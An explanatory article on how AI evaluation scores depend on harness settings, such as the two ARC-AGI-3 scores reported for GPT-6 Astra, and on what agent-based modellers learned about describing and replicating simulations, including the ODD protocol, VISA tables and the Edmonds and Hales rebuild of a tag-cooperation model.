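# Documenting and replicating evaluations of AI systems

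## Simulations, evaluations and what it means to repeat one

In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It played through the standard software that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses to connect models to the games. With different software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, the same model scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

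ARC Prize publishes both scores, labeled separately, because they measure different things. The lower score can be used to compare different companies' models under the same minimal conditions. The higher one measures Astra with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. Press coverage often dropped the labels, and the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without them. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made the same comparison.

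Scores like these depend on code and settings that most readers never see. Documenting an evaluation means recording them so that others can interpret the score and try to reproduce it. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Researchers who simulate societies and markets on computers ran into much the same problem in the 1990s and have worked on it since.

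### Simulations and evaluations

A simulation is a program that imitates some process step by step, so that its maker can see what follows from a set of rules. In an agent-based model, many individual agents follow rules and the overall result emerges from their interaction. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, give the example of a flock of birds. Each simulated bird lines up its flight with the birds around it and moves closer to them, but not too close; no line of the program describes a flock, yet one forms. (These agents are simulated individuals. An "AI agent" is something else, a language model that can take actions.)

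An evaluation gives an AI system tasks, grades what it does and reports a result. The runner is the software that loads the tasks, sends them to the system under test, and grades and stores the answers. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, so that a model that only produces text can play a game or repair software. The harness is the runner and the scaffold together.

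The grader, which can be a test, a rule, a person or another model, decides whether an answer counts as correct. It can make mistakes that the score alone doesn't reveal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a customer-service test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better outcome, but the evaluation as written counted the attempt as a failure.

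A parameter is a value or option that someone fixes before a run. Examples are the mutation rate in an agent-based model and, in an evaluation, the number of attempts per task or the token limit (a cap on how much text the model may process or produce). When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, it found that the official harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Few people who read the scores would have known about this limit, which is also a parameter. Evaluators sometimes adjust parameters to get a system to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation.

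The literature uses these words loosely. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which corresponds to the runner, from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", so "harness" can refer to either of two layers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that current papers treat "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. A reader who learns that two results came from "different harnesses" therefore still has to find out which layer changed. In Astra's case, the games stayed the same, but the scaffolds differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model could use.

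### Re-running and replicating

Wilensky and Rand distinguish a conceptual model from its implementation. The conceptual model is a description in words or equations, which can't be executed and always leaves some choices open. The implementation is a program that puts the description into executable form. One of their examples is Robert Axelrod and Ross Hammond's model of ethnocentrism, whose text gives each agent "a initial value of 12%" as its potential to reproduce. The text doesn't make clear whether the program sets that value once or resets it in every time period, so Wilensky had to ask Axelrod by email.

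Evaluations have the same two layers. The closest equivalent to a conceptual model is the evaluation protocol. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses this term for the decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. The network treats writing the evaluation code as a separate, later step. Whoever writes that code decides whatever the protocol left open.

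The two layers allow two ways to repeat a result. A re-run executes the original code with the original settings. In a replication, someone writes a new implementation from the description and compares its results with the original's.

A re-run shows whether the saved files are enough to produce the published number. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2018) makes finer distinctions, which slides from ReScience (2021), a journal of computational replications, present as practical questions. One is whether the program still runs after a year. Another is whether it gives the same results, which requires a saved random seed (the number that starts the program's sequence of random draws). A third is whether someone else can run it, which requires a record of the surrounding software. These three questions concern the original code. The question "Did you describe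 everything?" appears only under replication.

A replication can answer that last question, but a re-run can't, because it repeats any mistake or unmentioned choice in the code. If the new program gives different results, the fault may lie in the new program, the old one or the written description the new program was based on.

In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of check when they tried to rebuild a 2016 simulation by Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman. The simulation models a stock market split across two exchanges, in which a fast trader profits from momentary price gaps. Wah and Wellman had released code with a later paper, but its output did not match the published results, and the article alone lacked details needed for a new implementation. By combining the code and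 the article, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues recovered the same qualitative patterns for most measures.

They also found that one trading rule could be interpreted in a second way. Wah and Wellman had reported that splitting the market had mixed effects. Under the second interpretation, splitting the market shortened the time to complete a trade in every experiment and left traders better off in most. Rerunning the original program would not have revealed this ambiguity.

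### Three standards of agreement

Whether two sets of results agree depends on how close they have to be. The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996), which tested whether one simulation could reproduce the results of another that had a quite different purpose.

The target was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Each cell of a square grid holds a village with five cultural attributes, such as dress or language, and each attribute takes one of fifteen values. At every step the program randomly picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the villages match on that attribute, the first copies the neighbour's value on some other attribute where they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more alike, and neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The run stops when every pair of neighbours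 agrees on everything or on nothing, and the result is the number of cultural regions that remain.

The other program was Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, in which agents move about, eat, trade and fight. Epstein and Axtell fixed the agents in place, put one on every cell and replaced their own rules with Axelrod's. They worked from his draft text and a meeting that cleared up its ambiguities, and deliberately did not consult his source code. The work took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37. In one respect it was harder than an ordinary replication, because Sugarscape already existed and had not been designed for this comparison.

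**Numerical identity**, the strictest standard, requires both implementations to give the same numbers. In five of the nine settings in one set of comparisons, both programs averaged exactly 1.0 region over ten runs. This match is less impressive than it looks, because an average of exactly one means that every run ended in a single uniform culture, so the programs had no room to differ. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues point out that where chance plays a larger part, identity is generally unattainable unless the two programs share roughly the same code, including the random number generator and its seed.

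**Distributional equivalence** asks for less: statistical tests cannot tell the two sets of results apart. With 100 villages, Axelrod's program produced 20.0 regions on average and the adapted Sugarscape 21.3. Single runs varied widely in both, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 12.5, so a gap of 1.3 carries no weight. Eleven of the twelve comparisons in the study met this standard. To apply it, the second team needs to know how the original results were spread as well as their average, and Axelrod supplied all 210 data points. Journal articles of the time rarely contained so much. (A test that finds no difference is also weaker than proof that there is none, especially with few runs.)

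**Relational alignment**, which Axtell and colleagues called relational equivalence, is the weakest standard. It requires only that outputs change in the same direction in both models when the inputs change. The twelfth comparison, on a 20 by 20 grid, gave 16.25 regions in Axelrod's program and 9.23 in Sugarscape, a difference the test detected. Yet in both programs the larger grid ended with fewer regions than the 10 by 10 grid. Sugarscape therefore reproduced the surprising part of Axelrod's original finding, that the number of cultures first rises with the size of the territory and then falls.

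The mismatch came from a small difference in how the two programs chose which agent acted next. Sugarscape went through a shuffled list, so each agent acted once before any acted again. Axelrod's program picked a village at random each time, so some villages acted twice before others had acted at all. The team had noticed this difference at the start but judged it too minor to remove. After they changed Sugarscape to use Axelrod's method, it averaged 14.8 regions on the large grid and all twelve comparisons passed.

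The standard a replication should meet depends on the claim. A claim that one AI model outperforms another requires the order to hold up, while a reported score of 62.7% requires a stricter standard. Wilensky and Rand advise choosing the standard and the measures in advance, and their own replication of the ethnocentrism model suggests why. They aimed for distributional equivalence on three measures, but one of these, the share of cooperative actions, still differed at the end (76.77% against 74.15%). They set it aside because the original paper's main claim concerned ethnocentrism, which is a sound reason, but they gave it after seeing the results.

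### Six ways in which a replication can differ

A new implementation always differs from the original in some way. Wilensky and Rand list six dimensions of difference, from least to most likely to change the results.

| Dimension | What changes | What a different result may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The same person writes the program again later | A description too thin even for its own author |
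| Hardware | The program runs on another machine or platform | Sensitivity to small technical matters, such as the order of events |
| Language | The new program uses another programming language | A gap between description and program, or a different treatment of details such as decimal arithmetic |
| Toolkit | The new program uses another library of ready-made modelling code | An unclear description, or a quirk of the toolkit |
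| Algorithm | The program carries out the same step by another procedure | Dependence on a choice that the description left open |
| Author | Other people write the program | A description that does not work for a stranger |

Their replication of the ethnocentrism model varied all six at once, which made the source of any disagreement hard to find. They first suspected the interactions between neighbouring agents, which happened one after another in the original and simultaneously in the replication. Rand rewrote this part, but the results did not change, and he and Wilensky then proved that the two procedures always produce the same result.

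The order of events mattered, although it had looked unimportant. In the copy, agents reproduced before they interacted, so newcomers had no chance to improve their odds of having offspring. The population shrank and the results became more erratic. The copy also never shuffled its list of agents, which made these problems worse because the same agents got first claim on empty space in every round.

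### Why agent-based modelling is a useful precedent

Nobody could have said beforehand which of those choices would matter. Results of this sort come only from running code, which is full of small decisions that its authors may not think worth mentioning. AI evaluations have the same problem. No one can work out Astra's score from a description of the games, and a short methods paragraph tends to leave out details such as whether a harness keeps or discards old reasoning. Agent-based modellers have responded with a standard format for describing models, the ODD protocol, and with a published record of replications that includes failures as well as successes. But that record is skewed towards successes. ReScience counted 72 published articles in 2021 with a replication rate of 100%, which its slides call a "strong bias".

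Axelrod could give his entire culture model, about 1,500 lines of Pascal, to anyone who asked, but the AI system in an evaluation is often a remote service. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, but OpenAI keeps Astra itself, and ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the higher-scoring harness preserves between requests. The owner of a remote model can alter or withdraw it, and an outside tester may be unable to tell that it has changed. Someone who runs the same harness with the same settings a year later may therefore get a different score for a reason that no description of the evaluation could have included. With a remote model, time is one of the first things to suspect when a result changes, although Wilensky and Rand ranked it as the dimension least likely to change one.

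## Describing a simulation so that others can rebuild it

When agent-based models spread through ecology in the 1990s and the social sciences from about 2000, modellers had no agreed way to describe them. Readers did not know where in an article to look for the order of events or the starting state, and often the article contained neither. In 2006 a group of modellers led by the ecologist Volker Grimm published a standard format, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which they revised in 2010. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current version.

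An ODD description is written for human readers, with equations and short algorithms where needed. It does not depend on any programming language and should contain enough detail for a stranger to rebuild the model. By November 2019, Google Scholar listed 2,258 citations of the 2006 article, but the proportion of agent-based papers that use ODD has grown significantly only in the life sciences.

### The seven elements

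Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. Households of two colours live on a grid. When too few of a household's neighbours share its colour, it moves to an empty cell chosen at random. The two colours can end up in separate districts even if every household would accept a mixed one.

An ODD description has seven elements in a fixed order, so that readers get an overview before the details. The first is *purpose and patterns*, where the author states which question the model should answer and which observations it must reproduce to be good enough for that purpose. Without this, readers can't judge whether the model succeeded or why it contains the parts it does. *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm et al., 2020) warns against purposes such as to "explore" or "investigate" a system, which often mean that the modeller combined some mechanisms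 and observed the result. Patterns were added to this element in 2020. The guidance also asks authors to include patterns that they had considered essential but that the model never reproduced, since listing only the successes would make the model look better tested than it is.

Under *entities, state variables and scales*, the author lists what the model contains, what can vary about each thing, and how much space and time a run covers. Authors often confuse state variables with parameters, which stay fixed. Grimm's test is to ask what is the least you would have to save to stop a run and later resume it in exactly the same state. For Schelling's households, the answer is colour and location. The share of like-coloured neighbours is not a state variable, because the program can calculate it from those two. The author also states here whether opposite edges of the grid join. Every cell has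 eight neighbouring cells if they do, but a corner cell has only three if they don't. A rebuilder who guesses wrong will get different neighbourhoods all along the border.

*Process overview and scheduling* covers who does what in each time step, in which order, and when the state variables change. The mismatch between Axelrod's culture model and its Sugarscape copy came from a difference in scheduling. No other element contains the order of execution, so readers can't recover it if the author omits it here. The author also has to say whether a shared variable changes after each agent acts, so that later agents respond to the new value, or only after all of them have acted. Flow charts can help, but in Grimm's experience they rarely define a schedule completely.

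In the fourth element, *design concepts*, the author explains how they thought about eleven features of agent-based models (discussed in the next part of this section).

*Initialization* describes the model's state at the start of a run: how many agents there are, where they are and what values their variables have. If the author leaves this out, the rebuilder has to invent a starting state, and a difference in the results may then come from that state instead of the rules.

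*Input data* are data the program reads from outside while it runs, such as daily temperature and rainfall. A rebuilt model can't be expected to match the original without the same weather record. Schelling's model needs no input data, and its description should include that fact, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the data were left out.

Finally, *submodels* contain the full rules, equations and parameter values for each process that the schedule only names. For example, if a schedule lists "grow and survive" as a daily step for animals, a programmer still needs to know how much the animals grow and which of them die.

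### The eleven design concepts

A model can be rebuilt without the design concepts, but they show how its author arrived at it and give modellers a checklist of decisions they might otherwise make without noticing.

| Concept | What the author explains | In Schelling's model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | The theories and earlier ideas behind the model | Mild individual preferences may add up to strong separation |
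| Emergence | Which results arise from the agents' behaviour and which the rules impose | Districts emerge; the number of households of each colour is imposed |
| Adaptation | What agents decide, and in response to what | To stay or move, depending on the neighbours' colours |
| Objectives | The measure by which agents judge their options | The share of like-coloured neighbours |
| Learning | Whether experience changes how agents decide | None |
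| Prediction | How agents anticipate the consequences of a decision | Only implied: moving helps if other places tend to be better |
| Sensing | What agents know | The colours in the surrounding cells, and which cells are empty |
| Interaction | How agents affect one another | Indirectly, by occupying and vacating cells |
| Stochasticity | Where the program uses random numbers, and why | Starting positions, order of moves, destinations |
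| Collectives | Groups that affect their members and are affected by them | None; a district has no variables or behaviour of its own |
| Observation | Which outputs the author uses to answer the question | The average share of like-coloured neighbours |

A simulation's result explains more if it emerges from the model than if the modeller builds it in. Suppose a modeller decides when each simulated person marries by comparing random numbers with real marriage rates. The model will reproduce those rates, but only because the modeller put them in, so the match does not help explain why people marry when they do.

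Few models use all eleven concepts, and most have neither learning nor collectives. For each unused concept, the author writes a sentence such as "Learning is not implemented." If an important idea fits none of the eleven, the author can add it at the end.

### A short description of Schelling's model

The description below covers one version of the model, with sizes chosen for the example. The approximate scales in element 2 follow Grimm's suggestion for this model. Italics mark the sentences a careless author would leave out.

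1. **Purpose and patterns.** The model tests whether households that accept an even mix of neighbours can still produce separate districts. It should reproduce one pattern: the average share of like-coloured neighbours rises between the start and the end of a run.
2. **Entities, state variables and scales.** The model contains 2,000 households on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each household has a fixed colour, blue or orange, and a location that can change. A cell represents one urban lot and holds at most one household. A time step represents the months a family needs to change homes. *Opposite edges of the grid join, so every cell has eight neighbouring cells.*
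3. **Process overview and scheduling.** In each time step, every household carries out the submodel "decide and move". *The program shuffles the order of households at every step. Each household moves before the next one decides.* The program then records the average share of like-coloured neighbours. *A run ends after the first step in which no household moves, or after 1,000 steps.*
4. **Design concepts.** See the table above.
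5. **Initialization.** The households start in random locations. *Exactly 1,000 are blue and 1,000 are orange, and all arrangements are equally likely.*
6. **Input data.** The model uses no input data.
7. **Submodels.** *Decide and move:* a household calculates the share of its neighbours that have its own colour. If this share is below 50%, the household moves to a random empty cell. *Empty cells do not count as neighbours. A household at exactly 50% stays. The program compares exact fractions and does not round them. A household with no neighbours stays. A household does not check the new cell before it moves there.*

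Without the italicised text, the description still seems complete, but two programmers could build different models from it. A household with four neighbours, two of each colour, stays if the program tests for "below 50%" but moves if it tests for "50% or below". The second program doesn't represent households that accept an even mix, so it can't be used to answer the question in element 1.

Rounding matters when the number of neighbours is odd. Half of five is 2.5, so a household with five neighbours needs three of its own colour. A program that rounded 2.5 down would let the household stay with two, a share of 40%. A household with no neighbours would make the program divide by zero unless it had a rule for this case.

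The order of updating is just as easy to get wrong. A programmer could list all dissatisfied households first and then move everyone on the list. Some households would then move even though a neighbour's departure had already satisfied them. The starting state is also ambiguous, because "half blue and half orange" could mean equal numbers of each or a coin toss for each household, which would give unequal numbers in most runs.

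Some of these choices may make little difference to the districts that form. The author can check by trying alternatives, but a reader who has only the description doesn't know which choices the author made.

### Describing what the program does

Grimm and colleagues found that many ODD descriptions lacked the detail needed for a new implementation, even when modellers had followed the format. They attribute this to how modellers think about their own models. Nobody can keep an entire program in mind, so modellers describe a simplified mental version or the story behind it. They also tend to think about the behaviour that emerges, while someone rebuilding the model needs the low-level steps that produce it. The 2020 version of ODD therefore includes the rule "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

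In the version of Schelling's model above, dissatisfied households move to a random empty cell, which may be worse than the one they left, and try again in the next step. If an author wrote that they move to areas where they feel more at home, a programmer who took this literally would add a search for a suitable neighbourhood that the original does not have.

Following the rule means keeping the program open while writing and checking each sentence against it. The author may then find that the code does something unintended, but the description is still true of the model that produced the published results.

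### Reasons, code and summaries

The original protocol did not address whether authors should give reasons for their choices. The 2020 version encourages them to do so, with an optional "Rationale" part under each element. For instance, a parameter value might come from the literature, the author's own data, or calibration (adjusting the value until the model's output fits observations). Knowing the source helps readers decide how much to trust the value and whether they can reuse that part of the model. Someone describing another person's model can leave out the reasons if they don't know them.

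Grimm and colleagues also now recommend publishing the code with the description, having given up the idea that a description should make reading the code unnecessary. They recommend using the same names for variables and procedures in both, and adding comments to the code that point to the matching part of the text. BEEHAVE, a model of honey bee colonies, has its description and program in a single file, with links from one to the other. A reader who finds a sentence in the description ambiguous can then check the matching lines of code.

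Code is also an incomplete description, because its behaviour can depend on the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and sometimes the hardware. Authors should always record the versions they used. Teams that don't want to give away years of work can publish only the key algorithms. Grimm and colleagues also want people to keep writing the description by hand, because explaining a model in ordinary language makes its authors think about why it works.

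All this makes descriptions longer. A typical ODD description takes 5 to 10 pages, and those of complex models exceed 30 or 40. Most therefore end up in supplements, which reviewers read less carefully. For the article itself, the 2020 version adds a summary that describes the model in a short narrative, with ODD terms such as *entities* and *schedule* in italics so that readers can find the details in the full version. Authors should write the full version before the summary. If they have only modified an existing model, they can describe just the changes, provided that the original description is freely available.

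### What TRACE and ODD+D add

An ODD description covers the model but not the experiments run with it. Grimm and colleagues compare it to the "materials" half of a materials and methods section. The methods half covers how often the authors ran the model, which settings they used, and how they analysed the output. The 2020 team considered a standard for this half too, but offered only a template because the same model can be used in many experiments. A replicator needs both halves, since running a perfect copy of the model with different settings can't confirm a published number.

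TRACE, a format that Grimm and others published in 2014, records where a model's parameters come from, how its developers tested and analysed it, and why they designed it as they did. The name stands for "TRAnsparent and Comprehensive model Evaludation", where "evaludation" blends "evaluation" and "validation". A TRACE document includes an ODD description of the model. TRACE documents are long, so they suit supplements better than articles.

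ODD+D, which Birgit Müller and colleagues published in 2013, extends the ODD protocol for models of human decisions. It adds elements on how simulated people decide, and on the theories and evidence behind their decision rules. Under ODD+D, Schelling would have to explain why households in his model react to a fixed threshold, and whether any study of real families supports this. A further extension, ODD+2D, covers how modellers used data to set the parameters.

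### A test with eighteen models

In *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (2025), Grimm, Berger and colleagues reported the first study, to their knowledge, of whether ODD helps with replication. They chose 18 models, all but one published, from fields including ecology, epidemiology and game theory. Each participant took a model they had not helped to develop, rewrote its description in ODD format, implemented it in NetLogo, a free programming language for agent-based models, and tried to reproduce at least one main result. Most participants were experienced modellers but had little or no practice with ODD or NetLogo. Three had never programmed before and got help from colleagues. Nobody used the original code at first, but participants later requested and received it for two models.

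According to the article's text, 15 of the 18 replications succeeded, two partly succeeded, and one, of the unpublished model, failed. The article's table instead lists 14 successes and two failures, the second failure being a 1999 model of how parents feed their young. A replication counted as a success if its main results qualitatively matched those of the original model, a standard closest to relational alignment.

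The work took 2 to 12 eight-hour days per model. The article gives an average of 5 days, which is the median of the times in its table; the mean is about 6. Axelrod's culture model took 8 days. Testing and debugging usually took the longest, partly because NetLogo had no tool for stepping through a program line by line.

Eight of the original descriptions lacked key information. Grimm and colleagues found that six omitted equations or rules, four omitted parameter values, one omitted a parameter range and one omitted scheduling. The original authors had to help in three cases. The article's text does not compare models with and without recorded gaps, but its table shows that all ten without gaps were reproduced. Of the eight with gaps, four were reproduced, two were partly reproduced and two were not reproduced at all. This suggests that the completeness of the original description strongly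 influenced success, although participants whose replication failed also had more reason to look for gaps.

It is harder to tell how much ODD contributed. No comparison group rebuilt the same models without it, so the participants might have done as well with the original articles and a good checklist. They also switched to ODD and NetLogo together, so the two effects can't be separated. And because they wrote the ODD descriptions themselves, the exercise shows that translating a description into ODD can expose gaps, but not whether a stranger could rebuild a model from an ODD description written by its original author.

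Most of the models were also simple. A NetLogo replication of inSTREAM, a detailed model of trout in rivers, took about six months, and other replications of complex models have failed because of small details. The participants did the work in 2009 with the 2006 version of the protocol, so the study can't show whether the 2020 changes help. Several of the study's authors, including Grimm, also developed ODD.

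### Tables in place of prose

Some modellers object that no format can remove the ambiguity of prose. In 2010, a team led by Edouard Amouroux called ODD a promising but incomplete formalism. Grimm and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that even text with equations may leave out something a replicator needs, and that many modellers believe "with good reason" that only the code is fully reliable. They propose linking the text to the code rather than replacing the text with formal notation, which untrained readers find cryptic. Some social scientists have the opposite complaint, that ODD's separate sections break up the narrative connecting a model's parts.

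*VISA* (Zhou He, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes replacing most of the prose in a simulation's description with eight tables. Four describe the agents' types, their variables, what they can observe, and the functions by which they act. The other four cover external data, inputs and outputs, the schedule, and the tests that the finished model should pass. Many columns allow only certain entries. For example, modelers must choose one of four execution modes for every step in the schedule, such as "synchronous" or "random-order", so they can't leave out the order of updating. Parameters without a source in data are labeled "Assumed".

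Nineteen rules connect the tables, and software can check them. Every variable that changes during a run needs a function that changes it, and every function must appear in the schedule. No function may use information that its agent can't observe. Zhou He also supplies instructions that let a large language model fill in the tables, check the rules and generate code.

Formal notation helps preserve details that prose tends to lose. One of the test models is Joshua Epstein's simulation of rebellion, in which citizens estimate their risk of arrest from the number of police and active rebels they can see. The VISA description gives this risk as 1 − exp(−k⌊c/(1 + a)⌋), where c is the number of police, a the number of rebels and k a constant. The half-brackets mean "round down". With two police and two rebels in view, the ratio is 2/3, which rounds down to zero, so the citizen expects no risk.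 A sentence saying that the risk "depends on the ratio of police to rebels" would leave out the rounding.

But the rules only check whether the tables agree with one another, so they can't detect a table that misdescribes the program. They also don't prevent imprecise wording. In the preprint's own example, sellers raise their prices if sales have increased and lower them otherwise, but a label explains the second case as "sales decreased". The label leaves out sellers whose sales have stayed the same, who also lower their prices according to the formula.

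Zhou He tested VISA on three models built by other people, and all three descriptions passed all nineteen rules. A new Python version of Epstein's model reproduced its pattern of sudden rebellions between long quiet periods. In the next model, wolves and sheep inherit the length of their stride. The wolves' stride evolved from 1.0 down to 0.78 when long strides used energy, and up to 1.18 when movement used none. The Python version reproduced this reversal, but it matched only the direction of another result, on the sheep's stride.

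The remaining model, of contacts between people in an aged-care facility, could not be reproduced. Its movements depend on a proprietary software library with no public specification, and some of its data were unavailable. The preprint presents this as a success for transparency, because the tables show exactly what prevents reproduction. That information is useful, but the failure undercuts the preprint's claim that a description that satisfies all nineteen rules is guaranteed to be reproducible.

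The two successful tests were qualitative, like those in the 2025 exercise. They do not show that someone uninvolved in the work could have done the same from the tables. Zhou He acknowledges that VISA's advantage over prose still lacks quantitative evidence, and proposes an experiment in which independent teams rebuild the same model, some from a VISA description and others from a prose one.

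## Rebuilding a published result without the original code

Replicators often have only an article to work from, with a description of the model, some tables and a few graphs. Grimm's exercise with 18 models showed that these descriptions often lack rules or values that a programmer needs. A program written from such a description therefore usually gives different numbers at first, and the replicator has to find out why. Working in a fixed order makes this much easier.

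### The procedure

The steps below combine practices from four published replications.

1. Choose the standard of agreement and the measures before running anything. Copy every published number for those measures, with its spread and the number of runs behind it.
2. List every point on which two programmers could follow the description and still write different programs. Include points that seem too small to matter.
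3. Choose the most plausible reading of each point and write the program.
4. Ask someone else to write a second program from the same description, without seeing the first.
5. Compare the two new programs with each other. Once they agree, compare them with the published numbers at every setting the article covers.
6. If a gap remains, check the code that calculates the measures. Then change one reading at a time and record what happens to all the results.
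7. When a reading closes the gap, test it on published results that played no part in finding it.
8. Publish the list of readings, including the ones that failed.

The original authors can often settle an ambiguity with one email, but Wilensky and Rand advise replicators to finish a first attempt before contacting them. Otherwise nobody learns which parts of the description were insufficient. They also warn against reading any available source code too early, because replicators may unconsciously adopt the original programmer's habits and end up copying the program instead of testing the description. When replicators do contact the authors, they should talk to the programmer as well as the researcher who designed the model, because the program may differ from the design without the designer's knowledge.

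Step 4 doubles the programming work. The best argument for it is a replication in which two new programs agreed with each other but not with the original.

### Two rebuilds of one model

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt a model of cooperation that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature* in 2001. The model has 100 agents, each with a tag and a tolerance, which are both numbers between 0 and 1. In every generation, each agent meets a fixed number of randomly chosen others. This number is the number of pairings. Agent A donates to agent B if

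|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A.

A donation takes 0.1 points from A and gives B 1 point. At the end of the generation, agents with more points tend to have more offspring. The offspring inherit both numbers, but each has a 10% chance of getting a new random tag and a 10% chance of a small change in its tolerance.

Agents in the model don't remember earlier meetings, so they can't return favours. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod still found donation rates above 70% when agents had three or more pairings. They concluded that cooperation can arise without reciprocity when agents donate to others with "sufficiently similar heritable tags".

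The table gives the percentage of meetings that led to a donation. The last two columns show the results after Edmonds and Hales changed the rule for ties in reproduction.

| Pairings | Published | First rebuild | Second rebuild | Current agent wins ties | Opponent wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 4.4 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
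| 4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| 6 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

At two pairings, the published rate was 4.3%, but both rebuilds gave 42.6%. With only one rebuild, readers would probably have suspected a mistake in the new program. Two programs written independently are unlikely to contain the same mistake, and the results from these two never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. Because of this agreement, Edmonds and Hales felt able to criticise the original with confidence.

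They also needed results from several settings to notice the problem. At three pairings, all three programs gave donation rates between 73.3% and 73.7%, so a replicator who had checked only this setting would have declared success. Checking only for relational alignment would also have missed the gap, because the donation rate rises with the number of pairings in every version. The programs' results differed mainly where cooperation was close to collapse. They also differed when the cost of donating was high. At three pairings and a cost of 0.5, the published rate was 24.7% and the first rebuild gave 45.9%.

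The cause was a gap in the description of reproduction. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod wrote that each agent is compared with another randomly chosen agent, and that the one with the higher score gets an offspring. They didn't mention ties, which are common because every agent that has neither given nor received has zero points. The rebuilds picked the winner of a tie at random. Edmonds and Hales tried two alternatives. The donation rate at two pairings rose to 49.6% when the randomly chosen opponent won every tie, and fell to 4.4% when the opponent lost every tie.

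This last version also came close to the published results for different costs. At a cost of 0.5, it produced 26.2%, compared with the published 24.7%. One changed rule accounted for nearly all the discrepancies in both sets of results, so the original program very probably used the same rule.

The case also shows the limits of a second rebuild. The two new programs gave matching results, but both followed a reading of the description that the original apparently didn't use. The match made a programming error unlikely, but it could not show that the replicators had understood the description as its authors meant it.

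### How one comparison sign narrowed the claim

Edmonds and Hales also changed the donation test. In the original, an agent donates if the difference between the tags is *at most* its tolerance. When they required the difference to be *less than* its tolerance, the donation rate fell to 0.0% at every number of pairings and every cost they tried.

The two tests differ only when the tag difference exactly equals the tolerance. This becomes common because agents lose points when they donate, so those with low tolerance do better and tolerances fall towards zero. Under the original test, an agent with zero tolerance still has to donate to any agent with exactly the same tag, such as its own offspring. Tolerance can't go below zero, so no agent can refuse these donations. Under the stricter test, an agent with zero tolerance never donates, and such agents take over the population.

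This suggested that agents in the original model were helping only those with exactly the same tag, not those with similar tags. To check, Edmonds and Hales counted donations between agents with different tags and found almost none. They also fixed every tolerance at zero. With random tie-breaking, the donation rate at three pairings was then slightly higher than before (75.3% against 73.7%), so agents didn't need any tolerance to cooperate.

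Finally, they added a very small random change to the tag whenever the program copied an agent. Offspring still had nearly the same tag as their parents, so a model based on similarity should have given much the same results. Instead, the donation rate fell from 73.7% to 4.0%.

Tolerance did matter under the tie-breaking rule that matched the original, in which the current agent wins ties. With all tolerances at zero, no agent donated when there were six pairings or fewer. This is probably because agents with no points always tie, so each keeps its place and no copies appear, which leaves agents with zero tolerance no one to donate to. Some tolerance was therefore probably needed to start the first groups, even though the donations that followed went to exact copies.

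Edmonds and Hales replaced the original claim with the narrower one that cooperation without reciprocity can arise if agents are forced to donate to others with identical tags and groups with identical tags can copy themselves exactly. This gives much less reason to expect that people or animals would cooperate merely because they resemble each other.

### A harmless suspect and a misread measure

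Edmonds and Hales traced their discrepancy to one rule. Wilensky and Rand had more trouble replicating the ethnocentrism model, in which agents of four colours help or refuse to help neighbours of their own colour and of other colours. Wilensky wrote the first NetLogo version while listening to Axelrod present the model at a conference in 2003. One of Axelrod's graduate students later compared it with the original by averaging ten runs of each program.

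| Measure (average of ten runs) | Original | First comparison | Measures corrected | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative actions | 74.15% | 79.65% | 80.01% | 76.77% |
| Agents with the ethnocentric strategy | 76.31% | 69.14% | 67.78% | 74.73% |
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.47% | 88.09% | 86.97% | 88.71% |

In the first comparison, agents cooperated in 79.65% of interactions in the copy and 74.15% in the original, with standard deviations between runs of 2.22 and 1.55 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The *t*-value, which compares the gap with the variation between runs, was 6.4, and with ten runs each, a value above about 2.1 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

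The interactions between neighbours, which Rand rewrote first, were harmless. An agent that helps loses one percentage point of its chance to reproduce, and the neighbour gains three, so two agents that help each other both end up two points higher, whether the program updates them together or in turn. The values halfway through don't matter because agents never use them to decide whether to help. Rand could have avoided the rewriting by working this out first.

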